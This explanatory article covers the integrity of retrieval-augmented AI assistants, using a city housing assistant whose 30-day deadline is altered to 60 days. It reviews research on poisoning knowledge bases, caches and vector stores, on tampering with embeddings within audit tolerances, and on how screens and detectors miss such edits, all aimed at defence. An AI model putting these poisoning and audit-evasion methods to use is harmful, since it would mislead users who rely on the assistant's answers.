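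Checking a proof took about 6 to 11 milliseconds, and the proofs were 128 to 249 kilobytes in size. Producing a proof takes far more computing power. For an index with room for 8,192 vectors, it took 0.8 seconds and 11 gigabytes of memory. A proof covering 65,536 vectors took 24 seconds and 447 gigabytes. Preparing the index also takes longer, in the worst case 76 minutes instead of six.

*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, 2026) is a newer system that is faster and more accurate than V3DB. It proves that searches were carried out correctly over a graph that links similar vectors, the kind of index many live services use.

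| System and settings | Collection | Nearest vector ranked first | Time to prove one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, cheaper | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 45% | 6.4 s |
| V3DB, more accurate | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 50% | 29.2 s |
| V3DB, cheaper | 1 million vectors of 960 numbers | 15% | 13.4 s |
| V3DB, more accurate | 1 million vectors of 960 numbers | 19% | 264 s |
| Atlas | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | over 90% | 0.8 s |
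| Atlas | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | over 90% | 2.0 s |
| Atlas | 1 million vectors of 960 numbers | over 90% | 36.7 s |

The gap in accuracy comes from V3DB's heavy compression of its vectors, not from the two groups' different machines. Because of the compression, V3DB's search often ranks another vector above the nearest one. The proof is still valid in that case, because it only confirms that the server ran the search as specified.

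The fastest times apply to short vectors, and text embeddings are usually longer. Avramov and colleagues built a complete RAG system with text embeddings, and its most accurate version took 13.3 seconds per proof. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered answer quality by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.6 seconds for a search over 8 million text vectors of 768 numbers each. These times are too long for every chatbot answer but acceptable for an occasional dispute.

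V3DB's proofs take the question's vector as given, so a server that computes it wrongly can still prove the search that follows. The server can also refuse to produce a proof. The check also depends on the user having the current commitment. If release 42 is current but the adviser uses the commitment for release 41, a server that searched the old index will pass. *V3DB* leaves the choice of the current commitment to signed announcements or transparency logs.

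The commitment also covers only what the operator put into it. If each entry holds a document's identifier instead of its text, someone can change the text under that identifier without affecting the proof. Including a hash of the text would prevent this. A commitment to a vector doesn't show that the vector matches its text. Atlas doesn't prove that the links in its graph connect similar vectors, although Avramov and colleagues say that existing techniques could prove this.

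Because its rules are public, the city has the easier option of publishing the whole collection and its index with each root and letting anyone repeat a disputed search. Either way, the adviser learns which version the assistant used. But if the city approved an index that gives 60 days, the adviser can get a valid proof that the 60-day chunk came from it and will still have to read the regulation to discover that the deadline is 30 days.

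## How can the answers change when every monitored file is intact?

Many organisations run a file monitor, which records the hashes, dates and permissions of chosen files and raises an alarm when one of them changes. It would detect an edit to the city's deadline page on disk. But it can also report all 10,000 documents as unchanged while the assistant tells tenants that they have 60 days, because the assistant answers from copies in a database.

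Such a monitor may not watch documents by default. *FIM Recommendations*, from the security company Rapid7, lists eight file types that its Windows monitor covers, mainly programs, system files and configuration files. Customers can add others, but Rapid7 warns that "noisy" files, which applications change often, produce so many alerts that an attack is hard to spot.

A vector database's files are noisy in this sense. According to Qdrant's *Optimizer*, the database applies changes in batches and sometimes has to rebuild its storage structures completely. Its file hashes then change even though nobody has edited a document. An administrator who sees a new hash can't tell a routine rebuild from a write that turned 30 into 60, and will probably exclude the database's folder from the monitor.

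NIST's *Data Integrity: Detecting and Responding to Ransomware and Other Destructive Events*, a guide from the US standards agency, treats files and databases as separate problems. In one scenario, an insider alters files and their backups. In another, an insider deletes much of a database through a flaw in a web page. The route into McKinsey's Lilli was similar. For the database, NIST's example system monitors changes in the database and records web requests so that investigators can find the flawed page.

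### Where file monitoring stops

The assistant's answer depends on at least seven things that a monitor on the city's document folder doesn't cover.

| Place | How it can change while the files stay the same | Where to find the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Database record | A write command replaces the text of a chunk | The database's own log, or a comparison with the approved chunk |
| Embedding | The text stays, but somebody stores a different vector for it | A fresh embedding of the same text |
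| Index structure | The links between vectors change, and searches no longer reach a chunk | A slow search that compares the question with every vector |
| Live pointer | The alias moves to another collection | The alias's definition and the log of commands |
| Cache | An earlier answer comes back without a new search | The same question with the cache switched off |
| Retrieval settings | Somebody changes a filter, the value of k or the compression | The live settings beside the approved ones |
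| Page fetched live | The owner changes its website | A copy of the page saved with the answer |

The text that software extracts from a document can also differ from what a reviewer sees on the screen.

Some of these changes need only one command in a running system. According to Qdrant's *Collections*, administrators can change a collection's index and compression settings without recreating it, and the database rebuilds the index in the background. The counts in a collection's summary are approximate because the database may keep duplicates or deleted records for a while, so the city needs a separate command to get an exact count. Recent versions also show when a collection was created, but restoring a snapshot keeps the original date, so the date would not reveal that somebody had restored last year's snapshot.

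When the assistant fetches a page live, the city has no stored copy to monitor. Unless the software saves the text it received, the city can't later find out what the page contained when the tenant asked.

### Answers from a cache

A semantic cache stores each question with its embedding and its answer. If a new question is similar enough to a stored one, the software returns the stored answer without running the model. That answer can be wrong for the new question even without an attacker, because two questions that differ in one condition may have almost the same embedding but need different answers.

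*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2026) examines deliberate poisoning of these caches. The attacker needs no write access, because anyone who asks a question can create a cache entry. If the question is worded so that the model gives a false answer, later users who ask similar questions may receive that answer. Unlike a poisoned document, which a model reads and may reject, a cached answer goes straight to the user.

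Their defence removes parts of the stored question, then checks whether the rest matches the new question better and whether the removed words seem to have shaped the answer. At a setting that wrongly rejected 5% of valid entries, it blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of poisoned ones, depending on the type of attack, and added at most 0.11 milliseconds per cached answer.

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer as well as the question. The model generates the first few words of a new answer, and the system compares them with the cached answer. This reduced the attacks' success to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the cache's benefit for ordinary questions. The guarantee covers false answers that differ clearly in meaning from the true one, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong answer with similar wording can pass. "You have 60 days" and "You have 30 days" differ only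 in the number, so the city's case is probably among the hardest for this defence.

### Approved text with the wrong vector

In November 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured what can happen when a chunk's vector doesn't match its text. In their scenario, every text passes review, but the attacker chooses the vectors. To do this, the attacker needs a valid signing key, write access to the database, or control of the publisher's build process.

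Suppose the city's corpus still contains last year's notice, clearly dated, which gives a reporting deadline of 60 days. With its correct embedding, the notice ranks below the current rule. If someone replaces that embedding with a vector close enough to questions about reporting deadlines, the notice ranks first, even though all the stored text is approved.

People also accept vectors from strangers. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, offers many datasets with ready-made vectors, and that users often assume these vectors represent the texts. The researchers added false vectors to copies of three such datasets. At least one false vector reached the top ten results for 94 to 99% of the test questions. Checking the texts offers little protection, because an attacker can pair a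 false vector with a harmless-looking text.

Li and colleagues also tried to find the false vectors by counting how often each stored vector came up in a sample of searches. A vector that appears for many unrelated questions is suspicious. Against one version of the attack, this check cut the share of false vectors among the top ten results from 77% to 7%. Against another, which positioned the vectors using a different data source, the share fell only from 93% to 92%. Recomputing all the embeddings from the texts removed the false vectors completely.

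### The margin law

The obvious audit is to compute a chunk's embedding again and compare it with the stored vector, but honest vectors don't always match to the last digit. Wang and Tallent's repeated runs did match, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found tiny differences when they changed the number of texts processed together or the type of processor. An auditor therefore usually accepts a stored vector if its cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least some tolerance τ. This is the same as allowing the vector to deviate by an angle of up to

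α = arccos τ

How much an attacker can do within that angle depends on how close the contest for first place was. Let θ_r be the angle between the question and the right chunk, and θ_c the angle between the question and its closest competitor. The margin is

m = θ_c − θ_r

Somebody can turn the competitor's vector towards the question until the angle between them is θ_c − α and still pass the audit. The competitor then ranks first if θ_c − α < θ_r, or equivalently if m < α.

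For example, the deadline rule might be 40° from the tenant's question and the old notice 45°, a margin of 5°. A tolerance of 0.999 lets the notice move up to 2.56°, so it gets no closer than 42.44° and the rule still ranks first. A tolerance of 0.99 allows 8.11° despite sounding strict, so the notice can move to 36.89° and overtake the rule.

Even a threshold of 0.999 is safe here only if the attacker can't also turn the rule's own vector away from the question. Altering both vectors doubles the available angle to about 5.12°, slightly more than the margin.

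Over a set of questions Q, the share for which a wrong chunk could take first place is

HR(τ) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[ m(q) < arccos τ ]

The bracket equals 1 if the question's margin is smaller than the allowed angle and 0 otherwise. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call this the margin law. It matched their simulated attacks exactly, as expected, because it follows from the geometry. The city can use it to calculate its own exposure from honest vectors and a log of questions, without running an attack.

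More importantly, real margins are typically much smaller than in the three-number example of the tenant's question, where the deadline chunk beat the form chunk by about 27°. Across five English collections and two embedding models, the median margin was between 2.1° and 7.4°. The next table gives the exposure for a collection of Wikipedia passages. BGE-M3 is the larger of the two embedding models and MiniLM the smaller.

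| Tolerance | Angle allowed | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM | Exposed if the attacker doesn't know the exact wording (BGE-M3 / MiniLM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% | 0.05% / 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% | 4.5% / 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% | 21.7% / 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.2% / 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% | 81.2% / 44.0% |

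These percentages cover only the questions for which the right passage originally ranked first, or 78% of answerable questions with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. The last column is closer to a real attack on the city, since an outsider would rarely know how a tenant will phrase a question.

The top row allows for the largest difference that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic caused between two types of processor. The bottom row is based on running the embedding model in 8-bit arithmetic, a shortcut used on small devices. On the Raspberry Pi, this changed MiniLM's vectors so much that the auditor had to lower the tolerance to 0.904 to accept 99.9% of honestly computed ones. That figure comes from one model in one configuration, so applying it to BGE-M3 is hypothetical.

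### Why compression forces lenient audits

Many databases also compress vectors to save storage, since a vector of 384 numbers takes up 1,536 bytes at 32 bits per number and a database may hold millions of them. Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of 256 levels in the 8-bit format or 16 in the 4-bit format. Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces and replaces each with the entry number of the most similar piece in a codebook, a table of typical pieces. Binary compression keeps only the sign of each number.

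Binary coding keeps only the sign of each number in a vector. For example, (0.8, 0.6) becomes "plus, plus". Turning that code back into a vector of length 1 gives about (0.71, 0.71), which is 8° from the original. The vector (0.98, 0.20) has the same code, so it is restored to the same vector, which is 33° from it. An auditor who compares recomputed vectors with restored ones has to allow for errors of this size, or the audit will reject unaltered records.

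Feretzakis and Papaspyridis set the tolerance for each format at the largest error that honest vectors showed, and then applied the margin law.

| Storage format | Bytes for 384 numbers | Largest honest error | Exposed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 768 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar quantisation | 384 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar quantisation | 192 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
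| Product quantisation | 48 | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 48 | 41–47° | 100% |

The ranges cover the five collections and two models. An auditor willing to reject some honest records could use a stricter tolerance.

Commercial products use these formats widely. Elastic's *Dense vector field type* lists 8-bit compression as the default for version 9.0, and its *Optimize dense vector storage for semantic search* recommends a binary format for most text embeddings. Qdrant, by contrast, stores 32-bit numbers by default. Elastic keeps the original vectors on disk alongside the compressed copy, so an auditor could compare the originals under a much stricter tolerance. But that comparison would not check the compressed copy, which the search uses to find its candidates.

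To test whether a real index had this weakness, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis used FAISS, a common library for vector search, with 57,638 financial texts and product quantisation. For each of 60 questions, they altered the stored code of an irrelevant document that had ranked between 11th and 60th. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit. The irrelevant document then ranked first for 25% of the questions (95% interval 16 to 37%).

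The margin law put the exposure of this index at 100%, but the attack in the test succeeded only 25% of the time. The 100% figure is for an attacker who starts from the closest competitor and can turn its vector freely. The tested attack promoted a more distant document and could use only the codes available in the format. The researchers treat the 25% as proof that such an attack can work, and a better attack might succeed more often.

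### From exposure to wrong answers

Users aren't necessarily harmed when a question is exposed. In one collection with many exact duplicates, up to 5.5% of questions were exposed even at the strictest tolerance, but mostly because one copy of a document could overtake another copy with the same text. Without those cases, at most 1.2% of questions in any collection were exposed at that tolerance. The same could happen with the city's housing rule if it appears on two pages.

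The margin law also applies to each question separately. It shows that someone could redirect one question by altering one vector, but it doesn't show that a single altered index could redirect all the questions.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured harm in a separate test on the Raspberry Pi, using a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 100 answerable questions. They added one chunk, an editorial note stating that the collection didn't contain the requested information. Its text stayed the same, but for each question they gave it a vector as close to the question as the audit allowed. The model received the top three passages.

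| Condition | Note among the top three | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 75% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 74% | 13% |
| Attack, tolerance 0.904 | 94% | 39% | 50% |

At a tolerance of 0.999, the margin law gives an exposure of 17 to 25%, but correct answers fell by only one point. The law describes an attacker who promotes a passage that is already close to winning, whereas the note was off topic, and the allowed angle of 2.56° was rarely enough to get it retrieved. At a tolerance of 0.904, the allowed angle was ten times as large, and correct answers fell by almost half.

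The loss consisted of refusals. Incorrect answers made up 12% of the total without the attack and 11% with it. A tenant would have heard that the information wasn't available and might have phoned the benefits office. The test didn't include a chunk with a false fact. A genuine but outdated rule seems more dangerous than the note. It is on the right subject, so its vector would need a smaller change, and Ahmed and colleagues found that models often follow such documents. Nobody has tested an outdated rule with an altered vector on this device.

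Li and colleagues come closer to showing how one altered database can affect many questions at once. When they ran a complete RAG system on a database with false vectors, its answer score (F1, out of 100) fell from 51.8 to 37.0 on one question set and from 23.2 to 7.5 on another. Passing more candidates to the reranker didn't prevent this. But their database had no check on its vectors, so we can infer little from this result about a system that recomputes them.

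### Recomputing vectors and checking codes

The simplest remedy is to discard the supplied vectors and compute every embedding from the approved text. Whoever controlled the supplied vectors then has no influence on the search. Embedding 1,745 short passages with MiniLM on the Raspberry Pi took 73 seconds, or 42 seconds in 8-bit arithmetic.

Li and colleagues consider re-embedding too resource-intensive for frequent use in live systems. That may be true of their largest test collection, with 138 million documents, but the city's collection is far smaller. On a laptop's processor, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis embedded 57,638 documents with MiniLM in 277 seconds and 5,000 documents with BGE-M3 in 966 seconds. At those rates, 50,000 chunks would take about four minutes with the smaller model and two hours and 40 minutes with the larger one, assuming the chunks are about as long as those documents.

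The disadvantage of throwing the vectors away is that nobody learns about the tampering. To find out whether its publisher sent vectors that don't match their texts, the city has to compare the two before replacing the vectors.

An exact comparison would leave no tolerance for an attacker to exploit, but the publisher and the city would have to compute results that match to the last bit. None of the setups that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured did this in all conditions. Two identical machines with fixed software could produce matching results, as could a model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. A city that receives packs from a national publisher probably doesn't have the same hardware as the publisher.

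For compressed databases, the recommended check is to compare codes. The verifier embeds the text, compresses the embedding with the database's codebook, and checks whether the resulting code matches the stored one. Small rounding differences rarely matter, because almost all values that differ slightly still round to the same code.

The exceptions are values near a rounding boundary. Suppose an 8-bit format stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The publisher's computer calculates 117.5000001 and stores 118, while the city's calculates 117.4999999 and rounds it to 117. Because the city's value is almost exactly on the boundary, its verifier accepts 118 as well. If the stored number is 125, it rejects the vector. After accepting a vector, the verifier overwrites the stored numbers with its own, so a dishonest publisher gains nothing by choosing among the permitted values.

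Without the allowance for boundary cases, 91 to 99% of honest vectors matched in the 8-bit format, depending on the model and the machines, and at least 99.99% matched with product quantisation. Adjusting the allowance to the machines' rounding differences removed the false alarms caused by honest vectors that didn't match in the researchers' samples, and the verifier still rejected all 60 altered codes in the FAISS test. The coarse formats that make angle-based audits useless are therefore the easiest to check by comparing codes.

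Both machines need the same codebook, and the city has to get it from someone other than the publisher whose codes it is checking. Otherwise, a dishonest publisher could change what the codes stand for. The allowance also needs to be recalibrated whenever the model, software or hardware changes.

Most of the computation in all these checks goes into embedding the texts again. When the Raspberry Pi checked eight passages a second while its language model was answering, the model generated text 23 to 31% more slowly. Re-embedding at full speed slowed it by 64 to 74%.

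### Signing each embedding

Few databases offer any such check as standard. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) compared the integrity features of seven widely used products: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in check of the stored vectors, a test for unusual vectors on arrival, or a signed record of where a vector came from. The five dedicated databases did have access controls and encrypted connections. The survey relied on the vendors' documentation in May 2026 and covered only built-in features, so it doesn't show what customers have added.

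Access logs are more common. Qdrant's cloud service offers audit logs on all paid clusters, which record who accessed what and when. These logs could help the city find the account that changed a vector, but they don't show whether the new vector matches its text.

Wanger's own proposal, VectorPin, attaches a signed record to each embedding. The record contains hashes of the source text and the vector, the name of the embedding model and the time. The verifier gives separate results for a changed vector, a changed text, a different model and an unknown key. The city could therefore treat a changed vector as a possible attack, while a changed text may only mean that the document needs embedding again.

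An intruder who got into the database without the signing key could not produce a valid record for an altered vector. Someone who controls the signing process could, as could an insider who changes the text to 60 days before the software embeds it. Moving a record to another collection with its text and vector also goes unnoticed, unless the publisher included the collection's name in the signed part. Wanger acknowledges all three limits.

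Signing a vector's exact bytes may also cause false alarms. In collections that use cosine similarity, Qdrant scales every vector to length 1 on upload, which changes its bytes, so a signature made before the upload would no longer match. Lossy compression would probably cause the same problem if the database no longer had the original vector.

The code check catches a dishonest signer, who would pass the signature check. It misses an outsider who replaces both the text and the vector with a matching pair, but the signature check catches that replacement.

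### Links between vectors

Even if every text, vector and code is correct, a search may miss the right chunk, because many databases search by following links between vectors. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search, which starts at a fixed entry point, looks at the linked vectors, and continues from the most promising ones until it meets its stopping rule. In the paper's example with 12 vectors, the search finds the nearest one after looking at seven.

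A search may never reach a chunk that no other chunk links to. If the links to the city's deadline rule disappear, the search could end at the page about the reporting form, and the model would have to answer without the rule. The code check would still pass because it doesn't cover the links. However, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis think the check could cover another common structure, which sorts vectors into groups, because the text and a trusted list of group centres determine each chunk's group.

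Zhou and colleagues protect the links with hashes. In the basic version, each entry's hash covers its identifier, its vector and its list of neighbours. The data owner signs a root hash together with the entry point. The hosting company must return the entries it visited, and the user's software repeats the search on them. In one test with vectors of 3,072 numbers, this evidence took up 77.61 megabytes for a single search, 93% of it raw vectors. The improved version replaces the raw vectors with short proofs. It was up to 6.6 times as fast as earlier methods and cut data transfer time by up to 99.2%.

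This stops a dishonest hosting company from changing the links after the owner has signed them. The method assumes that the owner is honest, so an insider can build a graph without links to the deadline rule and have it signed. The proofs of Avramov and colleagues have a similar limit.

A city with 50,000 chunks can look for missing links with less work by running only its most important questions through an exact search, which compares each question with every vector and ignores the links. It can then compare the results with those of the normal search. Normal searches sometimes miss a close match even when nobody has tampered with the index, so one difference is weak evidence of tampering. If the exact search always ranks the deadline rule first and the normal search never returns it, the city should rebuild the index from the approved texts and run the questions again.

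## Why can a recorded and approved change still be false?

Rebuilding an index from approved texts helps only if those texts are true. The diff and the change record for the city's housing rule look the same whether the council extended the deadline or an official misread the regulation and a colleague approved the mistake. A reviewer can tell which happened only by checking the regulation.

False text can enter the approved version in several ways, and the evidence against it is usually outside the latest change record.

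| How the false text arose | What the change history shows | What could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| An employee misread a new regulation | A request, an approval and a matching hash | The regulation |
| An insider wrote both the edit and the request for it | A request, an approval and a matching hash | The department that supposedly asked for the change |
| An intruder altered the text at the publisher before signing | A valid signature and a higher sequence number | The editors' own drafts, or the regulation |
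| The page was already wrong when the city took its first hashes | No change at all | The regulation |
| Staff reworded the rule a little at a time | Several small edits, each with an approval | A much older version of the page |

### Slow edits and false baselines

A rule's meaning can change without anyone intending to mislead. Suppose the city's staff rewrite their pages in a friendlier tone. "Must report within 30 days" becomes "should report within 30 days" in spring and "should aim to report within 30 days" in autumn. A reviewer could reasonably approve each edit as a style change, but a tenant who reads the last version may not realise that a late report costs money.

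Automated checks with a threshold have the same weakness. Suppose a check allows a page's embedding to move by up to 5° per release, and six releases each move it by 4° in the same direction. The page ends up as much as 24° from where it started without triggering an alarm. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline would trigger one at the second release, when the total reaches 8°.

Spreading false edits over a year also carries a risk for the person making them. If a reviewer notices each one with probability c, then n edits all escape with probability

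(1 − c)ⁿ

If each false edit has a 10% chance of being caught, twelve monthly edits all escape 28% of the time. If the chance is 50%, they all escape about once in 4,000 attempts. But finding one edit exposes the others only if somebody checks what else the same person changed. If the reviewer takes it for a typing error, staff will correct that page and leave the other eleven. A running count of corrected errors per editor would make the pattern easier to see. There is little evidence on how this works in practice, because the main attack experiments inserted all their false text at once.

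If a page is already false when the city records its baseline, a later correction will look suspicious. The city can reduce this risk by checking its pages against the regulations before it takes the first hashes. It could start with pages that state deadlines or payments, since errors there do more harm than errors about library opening hours.

### A signed pack with 150 false passages

In October 2026, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested what happens when a publisher validly signs false content. They used the same Raspberry Pi and 950 Wikipedia passages as in their tests of nine invalid packs. They selected 30 questions that the small Qwen2.5-3B model had answered correctly and, for each, wrote five short passages that gave a wrong answer. They added these passages to the collection, signed it with the publisher's current key, and released it as a newer pack. The device's layered update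 checks accepted the pack, as the researchers expected.

| Result for the 30 questions | Original pack | Pack with false passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 30 | 0 |
| The injected wrong answer | 0 | 14 |
| No answer | 0 | 15 |
| Some other answer | 0 | 1 |

The model read three passages per question, and on average 2.9 of them were false. Half of the damage came from the model declining to answer questions it had handled before.

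Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also tried three checks that don't depend on the signature. One was a relevance gate, which blocks an answer if the best passage's similarity to the question is below 0.50. It is meant for questions that the corpus doesn't cover. The best passages for those questions scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.60 for answerable questions. The false passages passed the gate with a score of 0.80, higher than genuine evidence, because they repeated the question's wording.

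The other two checks compared the answer with the retrieved passages. A span check looked for the answer's exact words in a passage. An entailment check used a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A false answer follows from a passage that states it, and the injected answers received an average entailment probability of 0.92. The span check stopped one of the 14 false answers, and the entailment check stopped none.

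The entailment check was also weak without an attack. About a tenth of the correct answers scored below 0.001, so the researchers had to set the threshold close to zero to keep 90% of them. A larger NLI model might better measure whether a passage supports an answer but, like the faithfulness score, it would not test whether the passage is true.

The attack's 150 passages enlarged the collection by almost 16%, which any diff would show, and the researchers say a curator might have spotted their repetitive wording. They didn't look for the smallest number that would work. *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* suggests that this number can be very small in a small collection. In this 2026 study, a single false rule made up 1.6% of the knowledge base, and about 85% of the test prompts retrieved it. When false rules made up 7.7%, the average prompt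 contained 2.65 of them, and adding more had little further effect. These figures count the false rules retrieved and don't show how many answers were wrong.

### Screening updates for changed facts

A publisher could try to catch false text earlier by comparing each update with the existing collection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis reported such a test in November 2026. It used an NLI model to find what they call silent factual overrides, in which new text closely follows existing text but changes a fact.

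They measured the screen by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false edit gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect screen has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a screen scores two false edits at 0.2 and 0.6, and three honest edits at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The false edit scores higher in two of the six possible pairs of a false and an honest edit, so the AUROC is 2/6, or 0.33.

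The NLI screen had an AUROC of 0.18, meaning that in about four out of five pairs of one honest and one false edit, the honest edit scored as more suspicious. The model classified a near-copy with one changed fact, such as "60 days" instead of "30 days", as following from the original because almost all the words were the same. NLI models are known to rely on shared words.

A score of 0.18 is far enough below 0.5 to be informative, since reversing the ranking would turn it into 0.82. A signal that detects near-duplicates of existing text did much better, with an AUROC of 0.998, but the researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, so the figure needs confirming on new data. Rewriting the whole passage around the false fact also defeats this signal, because the result is no longer a near-copy.

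Even at 0.998, the signal doesn't show whether an edit is true. If the council extends the deadline, the accurate update will also be a near-copy with a different number. The signal can help the city decide which edits to read, but rejecting everything it flags would block the accurate updates that tenants most need.

The researchers also ran 19 complete updates through their verifier, and 17 came out as intended. Both failures involved content screening, which held back a harmless addition and failed to handle a false one that didn't overlap with any existing text. For example, a false leaflet about a grant that the city has never mentioned wouldn't contradict anything in the collection.

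### What the reviewer receives

A screen that looks accurate can still produce mostly false alarms, because honest edits far outnumber false ones. Suppose the city makes 200 changes a week and two of them are false. A hypothetical screen catches 90% of false edits and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. It produces 1.8 real alerts (2 × 0.9) and 9.9 false ones (198 × 0.05), or about 12 in total. The share that are real is

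1.8 / (1.8 + 9.9) = 0.154

or about 15%. This share depends heavily on how common false edits are and how often the screen flags honest ones.

| False edits among the changes | Honest edits flagged | Alerts per week | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a week | 5% | 18.5 | 49% |
| 2 a week | 1% | 3.8 | 48% |
| 2 a week | 5% | 11.7 | 15% |
| 2 a year | 5% | 10.0 | 0.3% |

The last row is probably closest to a well-run city. The reviewer would examine about 290 alerts for each real one and would reasonably expect the next to be harmless too, which is when a false edit is most likely to get past the reviewer.

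At two false edits a week, the screen is worth having even though only 15% of its alerts are for false edits. If each check takes ten minutes, 12 alerts take two hours, whereas reading all 200 changes would take more than 33. But the screen misses one false edit in ten, or about ten a year. The miss rate could be much higher for an insider who can try different wordings and submit one that the screen doesn't flag.

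An alert also has to lead the reviewer to better evidence. A reviewer who looks only at the diff, sees a fluent, approved sentence and clicks "accept" has no more evidence than the screen provided. Attaching the relevant clause of the regulation to each alert would make the ten minutes of review more useful.

### Requiring several editors

After the poor results from semantic screening, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend relying mainly on rules about who may change what. In their design, one content key is enough to add passages to a pack, but replacing or deleting existing passages requires signatures from several editors. A single stolen key or dishonest employee therefore can't change the housing rule.

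How much a second editor helps depends on whether the two work independently. If each misses 20% of false edits, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). Suppose instead that the second editor simply trusts the first half of the time. The share that gets past both rises to

0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12

or 12%. If neither editor opens the regulation, the second signature may add almost nothing.

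Additions are the weak point in this design. All 150 false passages in the October test were additions, so the rule on replacements would not have required a second signature for any of them. The city could instead require two editors to sign any text that states a deadline or an amount, whether it is new or a replacement.

The editors' signing keys also need separate protection. If the publisher keeps all of them on one build server, an intruder there can supply every signature. If editors read the text on one system and sign a hash that another system supplies, an intruder can alter the text before it is hashed. Editors can avoid this by computing the hash themselves from the text they have read.

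### Filtering out suspicious passages

Other defences start work when a question arrives and examine the passages that the retriever returns. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, combined three measurements into a trust score:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F is how well the passages support the answer, C is how well the passages agree, and P is an estimate of poisoning based on wording, structure and other signs. The system warns the user if T falls below 0.5. The researchers tested it on questions about common misconceptions, using four kinds of altered document.

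| Alteration | Share detected |
|---|---|
| An added instruction to the model | 100% |
| An added contradiction | 53% |
| Misleading qualifiers | 20% |
| A name or number replaced in place | 0% |

Each figure comes from only about 15 altered documents, and the true rate in the last row could be as high as 20%. An example helps explain the order. Suppose the altered deadline page fully supports the answer "60 days", so F is 0.9, and the other passages don't conflict with it, so C is 0.8. Suppose also that P is about 0.32, the test average for contexts with replaced names or numbers. The trust score is then 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.17 = 0.81, well above the warning level, so there would be no warning. Giri and colleagues conclude that tuning can't fix this and that detecting such edits requires knowledge from outside the documents.

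The second test used 40 rules for writing secure software. The system detected 58% of the replaced values, but only 29% of its warnings were correct.

FilterRAG looks for a more specific sign. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, noticed that texts written for the PoisonedRAG attack are unusually full of words from the question and the intended answer. A small model first generates an answer from each passage. The filter then calculates

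density = occurrences of matching words / number of different words in the passage

and removes the passage if the result is 0.2 or more. On one question set with GPT-3.5, this cut the attack success rate from 94% to 8.2%. The study counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response, and by that measure even a system without poisoned documents scored 8%. The filter therefore removed nearly all of the attack's effect.

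The test made recovery easy, however. The retriever always returned two false passages and two clean ones, so removing the false ones left good evidence. An in-place edit may leave no good evidence to retrieve. The density measure also can't tell the city's two versions apart, because changing 30 to 60 in the passage also changes it to 60 in the small model's answer, and the density stays the same. *RAGSentinel* (2026) argues more broadly that checks on surface text are weak because the attacker wrote that text.

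A low attack success rate can also hide harm that the defence causes. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions from clean and poisoned material, with and without each defence. The defences prevented some attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared without them. The defences ranked differently depending on how attack success was defined, for instance when a response had to endorse the false answer and not merely mention it.

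### Reading the model's activations

A false passage may look ordinary and still have a distinctive effect on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) records the activations in every layer at the end of each prompt and uses them to train a small neural network to separate correct answers from poisoned ones. It gives a new answer the label of the most similar of 100 known examples.

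Across three question sets and five models, RevPRAG detected 97.0 to 99.9% of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of correct answers in 13 of the 15 combinations, and 6 to 7% in the other two. It worked almost as well when only one of the five retrieved passages was false. Classifying an answer took about 2 milliseconds.

These are the best detection rates of any check on answers described here, but they depend on conditions the city may not meet. The operator needs access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models don't usually give their customers. The tested models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, are old and small. The false texts came from three published attack methods, and the detector was trained on examples of such texts.

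When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber real ones, as they do for the reviewer. If 10 of 10,000 answers are poisoned, a detector that catches 98% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest produces about 10 real alerts and 100 false ones. At the highest false-alarm rate in the study, 7.5%, it would produce about 750 false alerts.

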